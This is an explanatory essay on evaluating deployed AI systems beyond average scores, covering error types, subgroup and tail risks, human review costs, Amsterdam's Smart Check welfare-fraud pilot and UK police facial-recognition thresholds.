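# Evaluation metrics for deployed AI systems beyond average performance

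## What an average score leaves out

Evaluating a deployed AI system means measuring how well it works once people rely on it for real decisions. Evaluation usually starts with an average score over all cases, such as the percentage of answers that are right. This average is a poor guide to whether an organisation should adopt a system, because two systems with the same average can harm different people, to very different degrees, and can require very different amounts of checking by staff. Averages are easy to compute and compare, though, and they often suffice for a first look at a model.

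Organisations collect the evidence for that decision in a pilot, a limited trial of the system in real use. Most US federal agencies must give the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) an inventory of their AI projects, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists pilots separately from systems in development and systems in full use. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, a summary of the federal requirements, a pilot may be exempt from them if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt in or out where possible. Because fewer other safeguards may apply during a pilot, agencies have reason to measure more.

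Any result from a pilot needs a baseline, a measurement of how the same work goes without the AI system. The UK Government Analysis Function's *New guidance on evaluating the impact of AI interventions* gives comparison with the status quo as one reason to evaluate government AI. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* defines impact evaluation as establishing whether, how far, how and why a system had its intended effects. A system that is right 95% of the time does better than staff who were right 90% of the time without it, but worse than staff who were right 97% of the time.

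### Ten thousand messages

In an invented example, a chain of clinics receives 10,000 messages from patients, 800 of which are urgent. An AI system flags the messages it classes as urgent, and a nurse answers those the same day. The rest join an ordinary queue. The system sorts 9,500 messages correctly, so its accuracy is 95%.

The 500 errors come in two kinds. A false positive is a case the system flags when it shouldn't, here a routine message moved ahead in the queue. A false negative is a case it should flag but doesn't, here an urgent message left waiting. True positives are the cases it correctly flags, and true negatives are the cases it correctly leaves unflagged.

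| | Urgent (800) | Routine (9,200) |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the message | 640 true positives | 340 false positives |
| System passes it over | 160 false negatives | 8,860 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of routine messages that the system wrongly flags as urgent, here 340 of 9,200, or 3.7%. The false negative rate is the share of urgent messages that it fails to flag, here 160 of 800, or 20%. So a system with 95% accuracy misses one urgent message in five. A system that flagged nothing would still be 92% accurate, because 92% of the messages are routine. Developers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing the threshold score above which the system flags a message. A lower threshold means fewer missed urgent messages and more false alarms.

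### Who bears the errors

Suppose 9,000 of the messages come from patients writing in their first language and 1,000 from patients writing in their second. The system gets 97% of the first group's messages right and 77% of the second's, so it makes 270 errors on the first group and 230 on the second. The second group's messages make up a tenth of the total but 46% of the errors, and the system is nearly eight times as likely to get them wrong.

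An average can hide poor accuracy in a small subgroup (a set of cases that share a trait) because it weights each subgroup by its size. If a system is 97% accurate on 90% of cases and 77% accurate on the other 10%, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. If accuracy in the small group fell by ten points, the overall figure would drop by only one. The smaller the group, the further its accuracy can fall before the change is noticeable in the average.

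Small groups are also hard to measure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 1,000 messages from the small group, the interval around 77% runs from about 74% to 80%. A pilot of 500 messages would include only about 50 from that group, widening the interval to roughly 65% to 89%. Even when the figures are available, people disagree about which kind of error a fair system should equalise between groups, as Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot illustrates.

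Reporting results by subgroup is a fairly recent practice in AI, and an audit of face analysis did much to establish it. US government tests in 2015 had already compared results for men and women. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) looked at sex and skin type in combination. They tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%. For darker-skinned women they ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, and for lighter-skinned men they never exceeded 0.8%. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the subjects but accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors. Splitting the results by one trait would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program erred on 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but on 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Differences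 between subgroups are harder to find when nobody has thought to record the groups, as a later study of medical imaging showed. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing), was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the program did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger and made up only a fifth of the positive cases.

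A radiologist found that pattern by looking through the program's mistakes. The data did not record chest drains, so splitting the results by recorded traits could not have revealed it. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), splitting results this way is now the standard approach in medical imaging, but it still misses failures that stem from unrecorded features of the image itself. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses a related problem, where the records needed to define the groups are incomplete or missing. Software that clusters similar cases can help, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a simple version separated the chest-drain cases fairly well and did little on a second set of X-rays. In a pilot, an expert should read the errors as well as count them.

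### The worst errors and the silent ones

Suppose 5 of the clinics' 500 errors are critical failures, which do far more harm than ordinary errors. For example, a patient describes the start of a heart attack, and the message sits in the ordinary queue over a weekend. If engineers fixed all five, accuracy would rise only from 95% to 95.05%. Harm concentrated in the rare worst outcomes is called tail risk, and it has little effect on an average score.

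Weighting errors by severity helps less than one might expect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety score for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The score multiplies the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracts the result from one. Low-severity breaches have a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. For the clinics, with 495 errors of low severity and 5 of high, the score is 0.9871, compared with 0.9875 if all 500 had been low. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, including it would obscure an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. They also count violations at each level of severity, and for a pilot that count is more useful than the score.

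Even a count of critical failures can mislead when the pilot is small. If such failures occur in 5 of every 10,000 messages, a pilot of 500 messages has about a 78% chance of containing none. Finding none in the pilot is therefore weak evidence that none will occur in full use.

An average also leaves out whether the system gives any warning when it is wrong. Many systems attach a confidence figure to each answer. Suppose all 500 errors fall among the 1,000 messages on which the clinics' system reports the least confidence. Staff could then catch every error by reading those 1,000 messages and skipping the other 9,000. If the errors carry the same high confidence as the correct answers, reading any 1,000 messages would catch only about 50 errors. Accuracy is 95% in both cases. Evaluators test calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the system is right, partly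 to detect false confidence, meaning high stated confidence in a wrong answer.

### What checking costs and achieves

The clinics might respond by having a nurse check every decision. At 2 minutes a message, 10,000 messages take 333 hours. If the nurse catches 60% of the errors and never overturns a correct decision, 300 errors are corrected, 200 remain, and the combined process is 98% accurate. The nurse spends about 67 minutes for each error caught.

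Whether that is worthwhile depends on how nurses perform without the system. If a nurse working alone also needs 2 minutes to sort a message, the clinics have bought software and saved no time. Accuracy may have risen or fallen, and the clinics can find out only by measuring how accurately nurses sort messages alone. Any report on a pilot should therefore give the review burden, meaning the share of cases a person must check and the time the checking takes, alongside the accuracy figure. Confidence scores could reduce this burden. In the favourable case above, where every error is among the 1,000 least confident answers, the nurse could catch the same 300 errors in 33 hours by checking only those answers.

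The catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, is an assumption in this example, and in practice organisations often don't measure it either. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Review may also leave the harm unevenly distributed. If the nurse catches 60% of the errors in each group, the patients writing in a second language still bear 92 of the remaining 200. At the same rate, two of the five critical failures get through.

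### Judging the system together with the people around it

So the clinics operate a process made up of software and a nurse, and neither part's score predicts the result. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) criticises many evaluations of AI in operation for still concentrating on the technical part. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes an older project, PeopleLens, a headset that tells blind children who is near them. It combined an established model for locating people with a face-recognition model that had scored above 90%. On realistic footage, in which people did not always face the camera, the whole system recognised 10% of them.

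When the headset missed someone, the wearer could often correct the error by looking up towards the person's face, but wearers had no way to correct it when it announced somebody who had already left, and they were confused. Microsoft concluded that its testing should focus on the second kind of error, a choice that counting errors without users present could not have supported.

People's skill matters as much as their opportunity to intervene. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either by itself. Vaccaro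 and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

The first pattern is more common across many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone. Results varied widely between studies, and the second figure rests on a small part of the evidence, but it is consistent with what the same team had found for earlier systems.

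*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), however, analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models, both long superseded. People gained 16 points with the weaker model and 24 with the stronger, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In a second set of experiments, the AI gave advice without conversation, and people who received it did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. Many review jobs are more like this second arrangement, because the reviewer is given an answer and decides whether to approve it.

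Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 told participants the right answers. Those studies tended to report better joint results. The evidence is tentative because no study varied feedback experimentally, but it suggests that laboratory results may underestimate staff who learn a system's weaknesses over months. A pilot may likewise underestimate reviewers if nobody tells them how their cases turned out.

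All this makes evaluation slower and more expensive. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, accept this and propose three tiers: tests of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated users while developers are refining a design, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They argue that simulated users cannot replace real participants at the last stage because current ones probably underrepresent fatigue and bias, which affect a reviewer's catch rate. The required standard also depends on the person's role. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working unsupervised.

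A pilot is the best chance to make these comparisons. As Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, an organisation that has adopted a combined process sees only that process's results. It doesn't learn how the person or the AI would have done alone unless someone runs the case again. They recommend first running all three arrangements on a small set of cases. Their reanalysis of two medical studies, covering 8,723 readings in six settings, shows why one comparison is not enough. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone, though these were controlled studies rather than deployments. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the human and agent together did better than either alone, with a pass rate of 31.11%, compared with 18.89% for the human and 0.67% for the agent. Beating the AI alone is not always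 the right test, since law or ethics may require a person to decide. The clinics should still have nurses sort a sample of messages without the system, and score the system's unreviewed decisions on the same sample, before they commit 333 hours to checking.

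## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot: errors by group

Amsterdam's Smart Check algorithm (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) flagged welfare applications likely to contain errors or fraud. City staff began designing it in 2019, ran it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November. Before the pilot, the city measured how often its own caseworkers sent people to investigators without good reason, which governments rarely do. The city did not keep up this comparison during the live pilot, and accounts of the result still differ.

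*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the employment and welfare systems governments use. Amsterdam is an exception because it gave journalists its code and documents as soon as they asked. The error rates for each group come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. Relying on these totals requires some trust in the city. Officials could not exactly reproduce all of their own earlier figures, although the results were substantively the same.

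### A model meant to reduce investigations

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. The investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures a city policy adviser gave reporters for *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a story by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

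The city wanted Smart Check to reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that were justified, outperform its caseworkers, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as protective, because people who are overpaid have to repay the money, and finding an error early can keep them out of debt. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

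Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. It used 15 features of each application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee there checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from the benefits department, then made the decision. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

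The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. The remaining features can still indicate group membership, because any feature that is distributed differently in two groups carries some information about who belongs to which (*Algorithmic Fairness*, Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes, 2021). The city therefore had to test the model's results group by group.

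Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran what it called a pre-pilot on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

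Caseworkers had the opposite tendencies and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model had learned from investigations by city employees, so one might have expected it to repeat their mistakes. The city could not have seen that the model's errors were different without testing the caseworkers as well.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. One formula for such weights, given in Carnegie Mellon's notes, divides the overall frequency of a label by its frequency in the person's group. Suppose half of all past cases are labeled "worth investigating", but 60% of one group's cases are. Each of that group's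 positive cases then counts as 0.5/0.6, or 0.83 of a case, and each negative case counts as 0.5/0.4, or 1.25 cases. After weighting, the group's positive rate is 50%, the same as the overall rate, so the model is less likely to treat traits common in that group as warning signs.

On the test data, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse found that reweighting widened the gap.

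### One model, biased against both groups

Whether the original model was biased, and against whom, depends on which error rate one uses. Lighthouse published several for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants before reweighting. The counts below apply those rates to 1,000 applicants in each group, rounded to whole people.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
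| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Passed over, worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Passed over, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

The flag rate is the share of all applicants that the model flags. The false positive share is the share of all applicants that it flags wrongly. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong. The table also gives the false positive rate, which was also used for the clinics' messages.

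| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | all flags ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ applicants not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

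For Dutch applicants, the false positive rate is 137 out of 530 and the false discovery rate is 137 out of 346. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications were far more likely to face investigation than Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in theirs, but the model's flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. A critic could therefore use correct figures to accuse the model of bias against either group.

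The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials reasoned that unjustified investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions and missed the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

Their choice also had a practical advantage. To calculate a false positive share, a city needs only the total number of applicants and the results of checking the flagged ones. To calculate a false positive rate, it also needs to know how many of the unflagged applications were in order, which is much harder to find out.

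But an equal false positive share does not give blameless applicants an equal risk, because its denominator includes applicants who did deserve investigation. In these figures, they made up 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the wrong flags would still have fallen on the 40% of non-Dutch applicants who did not deserve investigation. Their false positive rate would have been 34%, compared with 26% for the Dutch. The city would have met its own standard, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 30% more likely to face investigation than a blameless Dutch applicant.

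### Why the definitions conflict

No amount of tuning would have made all these measures equal. Let *p* be the share of a group that deserves investigation. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the model flags. In a group of *N* applicants, the model makes TPR × *p* × *N* correct flags. With FPR for the false positive rate, it makes FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* wrong ones. If FDR is the false discovery rate, then FDR/(1 − FDR) is the number of wrong flags for each correct flag. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones cancels *N* and gives

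FDR/(1 − FDR) = (FPR/TPR) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

For Dutch applicants, *p* is 47.0% and the true positive rate is 44.4%. The right-hand side is 0.582 × 1.127 = 0.656, giving a false discovery rate of 39.6%. For non-Dutch applicants, *p* is 59.7% and the true positive rate is 59.2%. The right-hand side is 0.741 × 0.675 = 0.500, giving a false discovery rate of 33.3%. Both rates necessarily match the published figures, because *p* and the true positive rate come from the same table. The match checks the algebra but doesn't test the quality of the city's data.

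The calculation shows that the reversal comes from a difference in base rates. The ratio FPR/TPR is worse for non-Dutch applicants, but a larger share of them were labelled "worth investigating", so a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right despite the model's higher false positive rate.

Suppose the city had given both groups the same error rates, say a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 50%. The formula gives a false discovery rate of 40% for Dutch applicants and 29% for non-Dutch applicants, so the gap would have grown from 6 percentage points to more than 11. Lighthouse saw the same pattern in the real model, where reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates.

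*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives an equivalent equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk score. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that was equally reliable for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

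Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result. They set three conditions for a fair score. It should be calibrated within each group, people who have the trait it predicts should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack the trait. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in both groups. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so Amsterdam could not avoid the problem by returning the work to caseworkers.

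Equality on every measure is impossible here, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. If the wrong flags in both groups fell towards zero, both groups' false positive rates and false discovery rates would also approach zero. Lighthouse therefore overstates the mathematics when it compares the situation to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That trade-off becomes strict when developers redistribute a fixed number of errors, as reweighting largely does.

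### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse, the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists April as the start. The reweighted model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

In the pilot, the model's bias reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had erred in the same directions. The city had built Smart Check to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose. The hit rate, the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation, barely changed.

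Lighthouse convincingly attributes the extra investigations to the training data, which came from people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A threshold that suits the training data is too low for that wider population. If 7% of applicants really deserved investigation and the model kept the error rates it had shown for Dutch applicants, it would flag 27% of all applicants, and 89% of those flags would be wrong. The pilot's results were less severe, but it also flagged too many people.

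Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the differences between groups, which can shrink, grow or reverse as a threshold changes. Lighthouse found the reversal harder to explain than the excess flags. Reweighting may have overcorrected once the model was applied to a different mix of applicants, and chance may account for part of the gap in a pilot of this size.

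In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate.

### What the pilot could not measure

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether Smart Check was better than the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model biased and ineffective. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

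Neither account can settle the matter, because the pilot had no baseline covering the same kind of applications over the same period. Lighthouse states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. In the Pulitzer Center's story, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Both descriptions may fit the procedure in the Algorithm Register, where staff handled every application, but only after the model had labelled it. Under that procedure, caseworkers already knew the model's label, so their decisions don't show what they would have done without it.

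That leaves only a comparison with the past. The applicants, staff or rules may have changed between the earlier period and the summer of 2023, and any such change could have affected the hit rate. Caseworkers could instead have recorded their own decision on each application before seeing the model's. Or the city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone, though 1,600 applications would have been too few to measure the hit rate precisely. If caseworkers flagged 7% of 800 applications, or 56, and half of those flags were right, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate would run from about 37% to 63%. A year at the same pace would have narrowed it to about 43% to 57%. De Koning's request for more time was statistically reasonable, provided the city also restored the comparison.

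The labels were a deeper problem. Every error rate for Smart Check depends on somebody deciding whether an application was "worth investigating", and the city admitted that its staff interpreted this subjectively. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct were errors. Suppose one in ten of the correct flags on non-Dutch applicants was mistaken. The false discovery rate for that group would rise from 33% to 40%, and the apparent bias against Dutch applicants would disappear. Biased labelling might also have produced part of the difference in true rates between the groups, and that difference causes the conflict between definitions. A pilot can test for this by having two investigators judge the same sample independently, without seeing the model's score or, where possible, the applicant's nationality. *Automating Suspicion*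 (2026), Amnesty International's report on government risk profiling, argues that nobody can reliably measure an individual's risk of committing welfare fraud, so better labelling would not fix such a model.

The city also knew little about the cases that the model missed. Unflagged applications went through ordinary processing, and although staff could still refer one to investigators, nobody systematically investigated a sample of them. The missed cases that came to light were therefore mostly those that a caseworker would have noticed anyway. Without a good estimate of the rest, the city could not know the model's true positive rate, and it would not have been able to tell whether a drop in investigations came from better targeting or more missed errors.

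Investigating a random sample of unflagged applicants would fill this gap, but it would subject people to scrutiny without any reason to suspect them, which the project was supposed to reduce. It would also be inefficient. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, and at that rate 100 random investigations would uncover about three cases. A paper review without consequences, like the one in the pre-pilot, would be less harmful, but it would miss whatever only a full investigation can find.

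### Whether the city should have tried

The Participation Council told the city to stop in March 2022, more than a year before the live pilot. It thought profiling every applicant was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent, and it objected to variables such as year of birth. The city removed those variables but went ahead with the pilot.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city had asked for advice, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model biased against people with certain combinations of traits, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that these biases would be hard to detect. The widened gap for parents supports his general point, though Lighthouse's data did not include such combinations. Amnesty International objects to the whole approach, arguing that fairness measures at best spread the harm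 of wrongful suspicion more evenly and that governments should ban risk profiling in social security. This dispute is partly about values, which error rates can't settle. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

Others see the pilot as a kind of success. The city tested whether Smart Check was effective and fair, concluded that it could not show that it was, and stopped after a few months. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city roughly estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Rotterdam, by contrast, used a welfare-fraud model to select people for investigation from 2017 to 2021, although the city's own evaluation found it only marginally better than random selection,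 according to Amnesty International.

The defence is fair about the decision to stop but weaker about the pilot's design. Smart Check could have scored live applications in the background while caseworkers kept deciding whom to investigate. The city would have had its concurrent baseline, and no applicant would have been investigated because of an untested model. This would also have revealed the excess of flags within weeks.

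After Amsterdam stopped the pilot, screening went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

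## Police facial recognition in the UK: one threshold, unequal false matches

Amsterdam's officials had to decide which of several error rates to equalise between groups, while British police had to decide only the threshold above which face-search software reports a possible match. A low threshold finds more suspects but also flags more innocent people to investigators. The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later. The system was already in national use, so each change affected real investigations.

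### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports around 25,000 face searches a month. Officers use these searches to identify people in pictures from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it takes place after an incident, whereas live systems scan passers-by.

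An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. Software from the company Cognitec scores the similarity between the probe and the custody images, then returns a list of candidates with the closest match first. A maximum number of candidates and a minimum similarity score, called the threshold, limit the list. Without a threshold, a search returns candidates even if the person has never been in custody, but if the threshold is high, many searches return nobody.

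A trained operator then compares the faces by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it alongside the other evidence. Police treat the result as intelligence, and the rules require them to look for corroboration before acting on it.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test behind the Home Office's summary, measures accuracy with two rates:

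- True positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database
- False positive identification rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ searches for people who are not in the database

The second rate counts searches, so a search that returns a list of 40 wrong faces counts once. A false positive harms someone whose custody image appears on the list and does not directly affect the person in the probe image.

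### Nearly perfect, until the person is missing

The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 reference images, nearly all of them custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 images for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women, and Asian, Black and White men. The reference set contained another picture of the person in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914.

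With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the photograph in the last. Accuracy was almost identical for every group. Breaking this score down by ethnicity or sex would not have revealed the differences in false matches, because the score covers only searches for people who were in the database. Those differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and searched for people who were not in it.

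| Threshold | Right person missed, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Wrong people returned, per 1,000 searches for people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 16 correct identifications in every 1,000 searches for people in the database, and avoids 25 false lists in every 1,000 searches for people outside it. Raising it again to 0.90 loses another 55 correct identifications and avoids only 2 more false lists. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise.

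The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. But the Home Office summary gives a true positive rate of over 99% at the operational setting. If that figure comes from the laboratory's results, the threshold was about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match.

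### The gap between Black women and Black men

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. From these two breakdowns, one would expect Black men to be among the worst affected. If the ratio between women and men were the same in every ethnic group, the 5.5% rate for Black subjects would correspond to about 7.6% for women and 3.0% for men.

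The actual false positive rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Black men had a lower rate than men as a whole, and almost all the false matches among Black subjects came from searches for women. Breaking the results down by race alone or sex alone could not have shown this.

| Group | People tested | False positive rate at 0.8 | True positive rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 96.9% |
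| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Among Asian subjects, men had a higher false positive rate than women, although the difference could easily be due to chance. False positive rates also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. The laboratory published no breakdown combining age with ethnicity, so if the White subjects were older, part of the gap between ethnic groups could be due to age.

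These rates describe the people police search for. The candidates on the lists usually belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, but not always, so the laboratory also counted candidates by group. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of probe images from all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the probes to match police arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

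That is true, but the bias is still visible after the reweighting. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women account for about 1% of arrests and White men for 69%. Black women's share of the false candidates was about nine times their share of arrests, while White men's was less than half their share of arrests. The reweighting also lowered the average chance that a search for an absent person returned anybody from 34% to 13%, but only because White men, who had the lowest rate, now supplied most of the probes.

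### How much 60 people can show

The 9.9% figure for Black women comes from roughly 590 searches, but only 60 women supplied the photographs, about ten each. The photographs are not independent, because if a woman resembles somebody in the reference set, several of her photographs are likely to produce a false match.

If the 590 searches were independent, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could shift the result, would be √(0.099 × 0.901 ÷ 590), or 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory's published standard error is 2.6 points, about what 130 independent searches would give. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.9% rate is therefore roughly 5% to 15%. For Black men, whose rate was 0.4% with a standard error of 0.3 points, the upper end of the interval is about 1%. Sixty people are therefore enough to establish that the gap exists, but the upper end of the interval for the higher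 rate is still three times the lower end.

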